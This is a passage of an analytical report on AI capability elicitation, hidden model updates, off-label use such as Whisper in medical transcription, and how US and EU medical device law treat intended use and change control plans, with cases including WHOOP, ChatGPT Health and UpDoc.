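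Smooth growth in underlying performance is of limited help to someone writing a declaration, who has to describe a product in terms of finished tasks. A customer wants a program that runs, and an attacker wants to get into the network, so the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one. Forecasting also requires choosing the task in advance, so no one can forecast an ability they haven't thought of.

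Even experts who closely track one capability can misjudge how fast it is improving. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them, and estimates the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it had been doubling every 4.7 months. At the first rate, tasks would become nearly three times as long in a year, and at the second, nearly six times. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's estimates for the best models are rough because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more, but a declaration based on either forecast would have become outdated sooner than its author expected.

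### Better prompts

People can also discover abilities in a model that has not changed. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the questions they gave a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already released. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set. Anyone who had judged the model's mathematical ability by the earlier scores would have greatly underestimated it.

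Step-by-step prompting has lost most of its effect. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compares prompts on 100 problems across three increasingly capable OpenAI models, the last being GPT-5. Step-by-step prompting added five percentage points for each of the two older models and two points for GPT-5. A more elaborate prompt, with many rules about how to reason, raised the middle model's score from 88% to 97% but did not improve GPT-5's. On the full set of problems, GPT-5 did slightly worse with the elaborate prompt than with the simple one.

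This is partly because GPT-5 already scored 97% without help, which left little to gain on such easy problems. Developers also now train models to reason step by step before they answer, so users get much of the benefit automatically. One sentence seems unlikely to quadruple a frontier model's score on an ordinary test again. The larger gains now come from what people build around the model and how long they let it run.

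### Tools, further training and more computation

Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better support. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, traces the idea partly to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour. Apollo observed that models that fail a task without tools often succeed with a better setup. *Frontier Lag* concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the test setup is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The same applies to a declaration that lists what a model cannot do but omits the setup.

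*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares techniques for improving a trained model by estimating how much more training computation would have produced the same gain. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. They typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so customers who could never afford to train a frontier model could afford them. The estimates rest on particular benchmarks and on models that are now old, so the exact multiples matter less than the low cost.

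More recent studies measure the parts separately. One part is the scaffold, the program that runs a model in a loop, gives it tools and determines when it has finished. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternated between thinking and acting. The other two made it plan first, and one of them also had it review its progress.

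On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and including them halves the gap. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, so the comparison is imperfect. Starace cites a similar earlier result by Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with basic support and 62.2% with better support.

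Computing time is the other large influence. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, mostly AISI researchers, gave six models far larger budgets of tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. They also let the models submit many answers and told them, in half the runs, whether each answer was right. The extra tokens made a big difference on some tests and almost none on others:

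- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test that researchers already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points.
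- On HealthBench, a medical test, the gain was also about 0.3 points, despite a budget hundreds of times larger.

Results varied widely between models, and the mathematics average comes from only 12 problems. The scoring was generous, since a task counted as solved if any of a model's answers was correct. A user without an answer key would not know which answer to pick. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models gained 15.5 points when the researchers told them whether their answers were right, and 8.3 when they didn't. Hackers are better placed than most users because they can usually tell whether they have broken in. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on short hacking exercises were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens.

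With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of AISI's six longest hacking tasks. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt. A tester who stopped at the limit might have recorded that the model could not reliably do the sixth task, while a customer with a larger budget would have found that it could. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend that testers report performance across a range of token budgets. They found that newer models score higher and solve harder tasks at large budgets, so testing at a single fixed budget may understate each generation's capabilities by more than the last.

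### A new version behind the same name

Customers usually choose a model by name, but the name does not always refer to one fixed set of parameters. A developer can offer a short name as an alias for whichever dated version is current. If the developer redirects the alias, customers' software starts using a different model even though they have changed nothing. Starace dealt with this by requesting dated versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did not offer that option. The study lists the risk that nobody will be able to reproduce its results for that model.

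Mythos Preview's capabilities changed between versions that shared the same name. AISI first reported on the model in April 2026, then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the model, from Anthropic. The newer version solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and solved Cooling Tower, a range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. The first solution of Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to luck, and AISI concluded that "later iterations of the same model" can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do.

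Anyone who relied on the first report would have had the wrong figures, even though the model's name was correct. The date and version fields that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for model cards in 2018 would prevent this, but only if the developer issues a new card, or at least a new entry, each time it changes which model the name refers to.

### Undeclared work

A model's use can change while the model stays the same. In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model. Its documentation advised against relying on it for decisions in which transcription errors could have serious consequences. By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper to transcribe and summarise medical appointments (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2024). Users included Children's Hospital Los Angeles and the Mankato Clinic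 in Minnesota.

It is arguable whether this fell outside OpenAI's declaration. The hospitals used Whisper for transcription, which is its intended use, and writing a note is different from making a diagnosis. But doctors rely on earlier notes when they decide on treatment, so an error in a patient's record can affect care long after the appointment. A doctor using the finished tool might also never have seen OpenAI's warning, because it came with a component two steps removed from the clinic.

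The warning was justified, because Whisper sometimes invents text. When a speaker in one recording said that someone had begun to pray after getting the telephone, Whisper produced "I feel like I'm going to fall" several times, according to the Pulitzer Center. Software developers told the Associated Press that Whisper tends to invent text around pauses, background sounds or music. A conversation with a patient is likely to contain at least pauses and background sounds.

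Estimates of how often transcriptions contain invented text look inconsistent. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, found that about 1% of transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and judged 38% of these harmful, for example because they added violence. A University of Michigan researcher found made-up text in 80% of the transcriptions he inspected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Concerns about medical note-taking tool raised after researcher discovers it invents things*.

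Much of the difference may come from the length of the recordings. Koenecke and colleagues used short segments, while the Michigan researcher was studying public meetings. If each short segment has a 1% chance of containing invented text, and the errors are independent, a 160-segment recording has an 80% chance of containing at least one error. Medical appointments are probably between the two in length, so a hospital that read only the 1% figure could seriously underestimate how many of its notes would be affected.

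Neither study tested Nabla's version, which the company had trained further on medical language. Nabla said its transcriptions do not go directly into the patient's record, and a second AI model checks each note against the transcript and the patient's context. This check can catch a note that departs from the transcript, but it may miss an invented sentence that is already in the transcript and sounds medically plausible.

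OpenAI had little power to enforce its warning. It had published Whisper's parameters under the permissive MIT licence, so a company could run the model on its own computers without an OpenAI account, and OpenAI would have no logs of how the company used it.

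## How does medical device law decide what a product is for?

Medical regulators have dealt for decades with customers who use products differently from how manufacturers describe them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software only if it is a medical device, which depends on its intended use. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers instruments, machines and similar articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", as well as those intended to treat or prevent disease or to affect the structure or any function of the body.

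Two programs with identical code can therefore have different legal status. A program that measures dark patches in photographs is ordinary software if one company sells it to building inspectors to look for damp, but a medical device if another sells it to clinics to track moles. The second company has to register it, report injuries and maintain a quality system, and would probably also need FDA review before the first sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices. Most reached the market after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, including in intended use.

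In 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device through the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded software for hospital administration, patient records, the display of certain data and healthy living, and some software that advises clinicians. These exclusions also depend on what the software is intended for, so a company can gain a great deal by describing its product as a wellness tool.

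### Claims, design and circumstances

The FDA guards against convenient descriptions with a rule on evidence, 21 CFR 801.4. The current text, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Objective intent is what the outward evidence shows, regardless of what the company privately had in mind. The evidence can be the company's claims, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances of its distribution, including the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it never advertised. An FDA official can therefore consider declared use, capability and actual use together.

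When the FDA revised the rule in 2021, some commenters on the proposal argued that only promotional claims should count. The agency replied in the Federal Register (2021) that the Act uses the word "intended", not "claimed". Four Supreme Court justices had made the same point in a 2000 dissent, though the majority left the question open. The FDA also argued on practical grounds that a claims-only rule would let a manufacturer escape regulation by staying silent or lying.

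In one of the court cases it cited, a seller labelled a cocaine substitute as incense, "not for drug use", and an appeals court still treated it as a drug. Another seller sold unlabelled balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert, and the judge thought the missing label might strengthen the case against him. Claims matter most when a product does nothing by itself. Honey, for example, legally became a drug because its seller advertised it as a cure for various diseases.

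These sellers were mostly hiding an obvious purpose, so their cases are an imperfect guide to a chatbot with thousands of innocent uses. A 1992 case about surgeons' gloves is a closer comparison. The court held that a manufacturer's denial that it meant to sell a device is not decisive, because who actually buys the product and how they use it also matter.

### Off-label use

Off-label use means using an authorised medical product for a purpose its authorised labelling doesn't cover. Doctors do this lawfully and often. The Act leaves practitioners free to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device for any condition within a genuine practitioner-patient relationship. The FDA regulates products and the companies that sell them, while states license the people who practise medicine. The FDA's definition of healthcare providers includes physicians, nurse practitioners, dentists and pharmacists.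 Patients who use their own devices in unlisted ways don't break FDA rules either.

If a manufacturer promotes an off-label use, the promotion is evidence of a new intended use that the FDA hasn't authorised. Under 21 CFR 801.4, however, the FDA will not treat a company as intending an unapproved use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that healthcare providers are prescribing or using the device that way. The FDA can still consider that knowledge alongside other evidence, as the lawyer Minsk (2021) pointed out.

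The protection also applies only if the device is already authorised, or exempt from review before sale, and the people using it in the new way are healthcare providers. A company that sells an unreviewed app to the public meets neither condition.

Before 2021, the rule had a further sentence, which LexBlog quotes, requiring a manufacturer that knew its device was to be used for purposes other than those it offered it for to supply adequate labelling for those uses. On paper, this obliged the manufacturer to revise its declaration as soon as it learned that the declaration was out of date. There is a case for the FDA's decision to remove the sentence, since a manufacturer cannot write tested instructions for everything surgeons improvise, and a duty triggered by knowledge rewards companies for not asking how their devices are used. But this rule no longer requires a manufacturer to change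 its label, even when it knows that off-label use has become routine.

Under the rule, however, another company can change a product's intended use after the manufacturer has sold it. A distributor or seller that intends a new use must supply labelling to match. For example, if a company took a general speech-to-text model such as Whisper and sold it as a test for early dementia, the new intended use would be that company's own.

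### WHOOP's disclaimers

WHOOP makes fitness bands. In 2025 it offered a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, which gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. WHOOP told the FDA that this was a wellness feature and therefore not a medical device. The FDA disagreed in its *Warning Letter* (2025), sent on 14 July.

The FDA mainly argued that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a product designed to provide one is intended for diagnosis, even if nobody mentions a disease. The agency had already cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices although their labels didn't refer to hypertension. It also cited the display, a gauge with green, yellow and orange zones marking a target range, and WHOOP's statements, including a description of its insights as "medical-grade".

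The FDA judged that WHOOP's published disclaimers could not outweigh the feature's design, and that they weren't working, because some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. Evidence of actual use helped the agency discount the disclaimers, but its case rested mainly on the design.

WHOOP refused to disable the feature, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August. A warning letter is only the agency's opinion, and a court might have found the idea of inherent association too broad, but the dispute ended without a court deciding this. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products. In June it wrote in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the feature, because of the new guidance and changes WHOOP had made to the product and its labelling.

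Under the guidance, the FDA doesn't examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices, and it did not concede that the feature had never been one. It can therefore still apply its reasoning about disclaimers to other products, and it could later withdraw the guidance without a change in the statute.

### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA published the wellness guidance on 6 January together with a revised guidance on clinical decision support software, which helps people make medical decisions. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) noted that the agency had not asked for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented both documents as a way to promote innovation in AI, although neither specifically mentions AI.

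The biggest change to wellness policy concerns sensors. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) reports that the FDA dropped its 2025 position that products estimating blood pressure could not be wellness products. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the new policy also covers estimates of blood glucose and oxygen saturation. The product must be non-invasive and pose no safety risk, its outputs must be for wellness only, and it must not replace an authorised device. A measurement that the FDA had called inherently diagnostic six months earlier can now be a lifestyle feature if the company presents it as one. The company's own description therefore has more influence than before on whether the product is treated as a medical device.

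The changes on decision support are narrower. The Cures Act excludes such software from the device definition if it meets four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, for example about a patient.
- It supports a healthcare professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

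In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted these criteria strictly. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the guidance added conditions Congress had not written, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). For instance, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave one recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met.

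The exclusion doesn't cover software for patients, because it requires a professional who can check the advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. In Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, Commissioner Makary said that companies can offer software that is "simply providing information" without FDA regulation, unless they claim that it is medical grade. His statement is much more permissive than the decision support guidance, but a television interview doesn't bind the agency.

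### ChatGPT Health

The day after the guidance appeared, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate health section of ChatGPT. Users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. ChatGPT can then help them understand recent test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, or compare insurance. OpenAI describes the product as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

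In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, written for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this statement doesn't exempt the product from FDA regulation. They start from the rule that one function with a medical purpose is enough to bring in the FDA, even if the others only support a healthy lifestyle. The agency can look past a disclaimer to design and actual use. People will predictably ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a strange mark on the skin to save the time and cost of a doctor's visit. If OpenAI hasn't built in guardrails against this, they argue, the omission is a design choice, and the intended use includes diagnosis.

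Much of this fits the wording of 801.4. The rule explicitly allows evidence from design and from known but unadvertised uses, and in the WHOOP letter the FDA set a disclaimer aside on such grounds. The protection for companies that merely know about off-label use wouldn't help OpenAI, since ChatGPT Health has no FDA authorisation and its users are mostly members of the public.

The argument from missing guardrails is weaker. WHOOP built a feature that produced a blood pressure reading and little else, whereas a chatbot that answers a question about a cough is doing what it does with every other subject. Martin and Peile also don't test how the product responds to such questions, so their conclusion is conditional. The features OpenAI chose to add would support their case better. A tool that takes in a person's medical records and explains their latest blood test is designed to serve that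 person's health, and OpenAI advertises this function. Telling someone what an abnormal result probably means is hard to separate from diagnosis.

The evidence of actual use is also somewhat indirect. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week, so it knows about the demand. But the figure covers all of ChatGPT and includes questions about sleep and recipes. To use it against OpenAI, the FDA would want to know how many people ask for a diagnosis and how often they get one.

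In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether two popular models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, could be induced to give decision support of the kind that the FDA regulates. Both readily did so across a range of scenarios, although the FDA had authorised no language model for that purpose. The models are now old, and the study measured what a determined user could get out of them, not what their makers intended. It is therefore evidence of capability, which under 801.4 must be combined with something else, such as a product built around the model, to establish intended use. Weissman and colleagues drew a similarly limited conclusion, that regulation may be needed if such models are formally deployed for clinical use.

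Opponents of regulation make a practical argument and a legal one. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) credits the agency's restraint with a burst of new products and low prices, such as $4 prescription refills from an AI service called Doctronic. The legal argument is that people have long looked up symptoms in books and on websites, and nobody treats a medical encyclopaedia as a device. Much of what ChatGPT Health offers, such as help with insurance or exercise, has no medical purpose in the Act's sense or falls within the exclusion for healthy lifestyles. But that exclusion covers only software unrelated to diagnosis or treatment, so it is a poor fit for explaining test results. ChatGPT Health also differs from an encyclopaedia because it can draw on a user's own health data, such as their cholesterol level.

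The FDA does not appear to have decided whether ChatGPT Health is a device. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices is not guidance and proposes no change in policy, according to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper leaves open whether a given function is a device at all, which is the question that matters most to many developers.

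Some of the paper's reasoning would still be awkward for OpenAI if the FDA adopted it. The agency proposes to rate a device's functions by how strongly they direct the user and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rate low. Advice on adjusting insulin, or on whether chest pain needs emergency care, would rate high, even though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make an answer less directive. The FDA would also assess whole conversations, because a chat can drift from general information into telling someone what to do.

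By late 2026 the FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include AI developers. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber asked the FDA not to use the word "device" for tools outside the statutory definition. The request is fair, but it doesn't help anyone decide which tools fall outside that definition.

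Under the present wording, the FDA could reasonably treat at least the test-results function as a device. Martin and Peile go further and say the agency should be obliged to act, but 801.4 doesn't support that. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about drugs used for lethal injection, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an FDA decision not to enforce the Act. A product can therefore meet the definition of a device for years without the agency taking action against it.

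### The European definition

The EU's Medical Device Regulation gives more weight to the manufacturer's own account. It defines a device as a product, including software, "intended by the manufacturer" for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Article 2(12) limits the evidence of intended purpose to what the manufacturer supplies: the label, the instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's assessment of the clinical data on its device. The list does not include the product's design or what customers do with it. The AI Act defines intended purpose in much the same way.

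The difference shows in *Brain Products*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2012 under the previous law. BioSemi sold equipment for recording brain activity and said the equipment was not for medical use. A competitor argued that it needed certification as a medical device anyway. The court disagreed, because a product that measures the body is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends a medical purpose. It gave sports equipment that measures how organs are working as an example of a product that shouldn't need certification. On that reasoning, WHOOP would have had a much better defence in Europe than it had against the FDA in 2025, provided its advertising kept to fitness.

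In *Snitem* (2017), the court deferred less to manufacturers. France required its own certification for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem, a trade association, and Philips, which sold such software for intensive care, argued that the software was already a medical device under EU law and that France could not require further certification. The court agreed that software is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even if it never acts on the body. Software that only stores or transmits patient data is not a device. The manufacturer's purpose still had to be medical, but the court identified that purpose from what the software function does for the doctor.

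Neither judgment settles the status of a product like ChatGPT Health. The regulation's recitals exclude general-purpose software, even when it is used in a hospital, and software for lifestyle and well-being. These exclusions probably cover ordinary ChatGPT. A version that reads medical records is closer to the software in *Snitem*, because it works on one patient's data. A European regulator would then have to weigh OpenAI's disclaimer against its advertising about test results, and could not rely on the 230 million weekly users. Even if the regulator won, most of the chatbot might remain unregulated, because the court also held in *Snitem* that when only some modules of a program have a medical purpose, only those modules need certification.

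## How does medical device law let a product change?

When a manufacturer changes a device that is already on sale, the intended use that the FDA accepted is the baseline for judging the change. For most AI devices, the FDA accepted that use through a 510(k), a notification showing that the device is equivalent to an existing one. The FDA reviews a single version of the device. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the system is based on the assumption that a device will stay largely the same while people use it, which is a poor fit for software that its maker keeps retraining.

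### Which changes need a new submission

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) before selling a device that has changed in either of two ways. One is a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", for example in its design, materials or manufacturing process. The other is "a major change or modification in the intended use of the device".

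A major change in intended use always needs a submission, even if the code stays identical, because the original clearance rests on a comparison with a device that had the same intended use. Suppose the FDA cleared a program for measuring moles because it was equivalent to an older program that measured moles. If the manufacturer starts selling it for assessing burns, that comparison doesn't support the new use, and neither do the tests, which used pictures of moles. According to the regulation's text in eCFR, the new submission must include data showing that the manufacturer considered how the new use might affect safety and effectiveness.

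For other changes, the manufacturer makes the first judgement. If it decides that a change to a 510(k) device falls below the threshold, it records the change in its quality system and submits nothing. The threshold is lower for devices that need premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. Any change that affects the safety or effectiveness of these devices generally requires a supplementary application.

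All of this starts with something the manufacturer does. If doctors merely find a new use for an unchanged device, 807.81(a)(3) probably requires nothing.

### The change control plan

A company that retrains its model on new data could easily need a new submission each time. The FDA proposed a way around this in 2019, and in December 2022 Congress added it to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as section 515C. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make any change consistent with the plan without another submission.

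*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is FDA's current guidance on writing a plan. It replaced the December 2024 version and, unlike section 515C, is not binding. The FDA Group (2025) reports in *RA/QA News Roll* that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy when it reissued the document. The three recommended parts of a plan are the same in both versions.

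The plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "improve the model" would not be enough. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every customer will get the same update. It can plan different versions for different hospitals if it explains which local conditions justify them.

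The next part, the modification protocol, is essentially a test plan. For each listed change, the manufacturer explains where the new data will come from and how it will retrain the model, measure the result and inform users. It sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It also compares the new model with both the original device and the latest version. Without the comparison to the original, sensitivity could fall by one percentage point at each update, always within the permitted margin, and be ten points lower after ten updates. If a new model misses the pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It can repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

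Finally, in an impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes all of them.

Section 515C requires every planned change to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA generally also expects changes to stay within the indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients. The agency says it would struggle to judge in advance whether a device will be safe and effective under most new indications. It allows some flexibility, so a plan can, for example, cover retraining for a subgroup of the original patients once the manufacturer has enough data on them.

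A manufacturer cannot avoid these limits by editing the plan, because the FDA expects most changes to a plan to need a new submission. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the Act, and the FDA can seek to have it seized or to stop its sale. A competitor that wants to show its own device is equivalent must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version updated under the plan, unless the FDA has cleared the updated version in a later submission.

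Most manufacturers have not used a plan so far. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026) cites a count by the consultancy Innolitics, which found that 30 of the AI devices cleared in 2025, about 10%, had one.

### One device, three updates

Suppose a program reads chest X-rays and flags those that may show a misplaced feeding tube, so that a radiologist looks at them first. FDA guidance describes a similar device but uses letters in place of figures, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the device has a sensitivity of 90% when the FDA clears it, meaning it catches 90 of every 100 misplaced tubes.

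The plan allows retraining on new X-rays as long as sensitivity stays above 87%. Because a test on a sample can only estimate sensitivity, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be above 87%, and the test must use 500 X-rays that show misplaced tubes. The plan also limits false alarms, since a program that flagged every X-ray would have perfect sensitivity.

After the first retraining, the model catches 460 of the 500 misplaced tubes, or 92%. The lower end of the interval is roughly 89%, which is above the floor. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells its users, records the change and releases the new version without a new submission.

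After another retraining, the model catches 440, or 88%. That meets the floor, but the lower end of the interval is roughly 85%, so the true sensitivity could easily be below the floor. The manufacturer has to keep the earlier version on the market. To release the new one anyway, it will very likely need a new 510(k).

The manufacturer then trains the model to recognise pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on the same X-rays, and it catches 95% of cases. The plan covers only feeding tubes, so this change falls outside it however well the model performs. In the FDA's example, the pneumothorax function performs exactly as well as the feeding tube function, but the manufacturer must still make a new submission.

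In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. After one retraining, the manufacturer notices that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to add this to the indications for use, but the FDA says this needs a new submission because the plan contains no methods for testing predictions.

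The example is less helpful when a manufacturer releases the retrained model without mentioning its new ability. The plan's tests measure how well the model detects instability, so they might not reveal that the model can also predict it.

### UpDoc

The first case involving a large language model appears to be UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, about 12 weeks after receiving the application. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that the company announced the clearance only on 25 June 2026, and described UpDoc as the first medical device software with patient-facing language models to be cleared.

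Two weeks before that announcement, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. It would have been hard to know otherwise, because neither the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), with the company's summary attached, nor the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model. Both refer to a "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent.

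A clinician first sets up the treatment, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, and can do so by talking or typing to the agent. UpDoc's software calculates the next dose from this information and the clinician's rules, and the agent can relay it to the patient. A dose can change by at most 20% at a time unless the clinician specifies otherwise. The app does not diagnose symptoms. If the patient reports one that the clinician's protocol doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

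UpDoc's language model collects information and delivers instructions, while fixed rules determine the dose. This division probably explains why the FDA accepted that UpDoc has the same intended use as d-Nav, an older insulin calculator without a chat function. UpDoc did no clinical testing for its FDA application, relying instead on software and cybersecurity tests and on studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely.

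UpDoc's change control plan covers changes to:

- default values and clinical definitions, such as the target range for fasting glucose or the maximum dose a clinician can set
- the insulin products the app supports
- dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting
- the interface, including the addition of Spanish or Mandarin
- ways of entering data, such as importing readings from Apple HealthKit

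(The decision summary mentions six categories but lists only these five, as does the company's own summary.) Each update must pass all of its software tests. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, so the same information always produces the same dose, and imported readings must exactly match those a patient would have entered by hand.

Some of these changes matter more than they seem. Raising the maximum dose removes a safeguard against a clinician's typing error. Adding Spanish to an ordinary app mostly means translating the screens, but if the app also uses a language model for conversations with patients in Spanish, someone needs to check that the model correctly interprets the numbers patients give.

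The list does not include replacing the language model. According to IntuitionLabs, UpDoc described a product in January 2024 that was built on several outside models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM, though the cleared version may use others. If UpDoc changes its model, it has to work out whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company could argue that it couldn't because the dosing rules stay the same, but those rules will calculate the wrong dose if the new model records a patient's glucose reading of 115 as 150. It seems that UpDoc should at least test how accurately the new model records what patients say, and it could have proposed such a test in its plan.

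### Changes to device software in Europe

In the EU, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices deal mainly with notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify devices. For the highest-risk devices, Annex IX of the Medical Device Regulation requires the notified body to approve any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, has published guidance on which changes to a device are significant. The guidance applies to devices certified under the previous law, which can stay on the market for a transitional period only if their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. For software, a new diagnostic feature or an algorithm that takes over a decision from the user is a significant change, but a bug fix or security update normally is not.

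The AI Act adds something closer to the American plan. A change to a high-risk system is generally not a substantial modification if the provider anticipated it in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, points out that providers can therefore choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one means more work at the start but fewer reassessments later. The FDA leaves less room for this approach because it prefers plans that cover a few specific changes.

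### Updates that a plan can miss

A plan can cover only the changes its author thought of, and a company that builds on somebody else's model does not control all of those changes. Schnurr considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the first assessment anticipated it. A device manufacturer could try to plan for this by listing "new underlying model" as a modification and running a fixed set of recorded conversations through each candidate model. This would show whether the new model still performs the original task, but it might not reveal that the model has also started giving patients its own advice.

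Even a planned and successful update can cause trouble in other products. In Schnurr's hypothetical hospital, four vendors supply AI systems that pass information to one another:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward and raises the alarm sooner for high-risk patients.
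- System D helps to allocate beds and decide on discharges, partly from System C's estimates.

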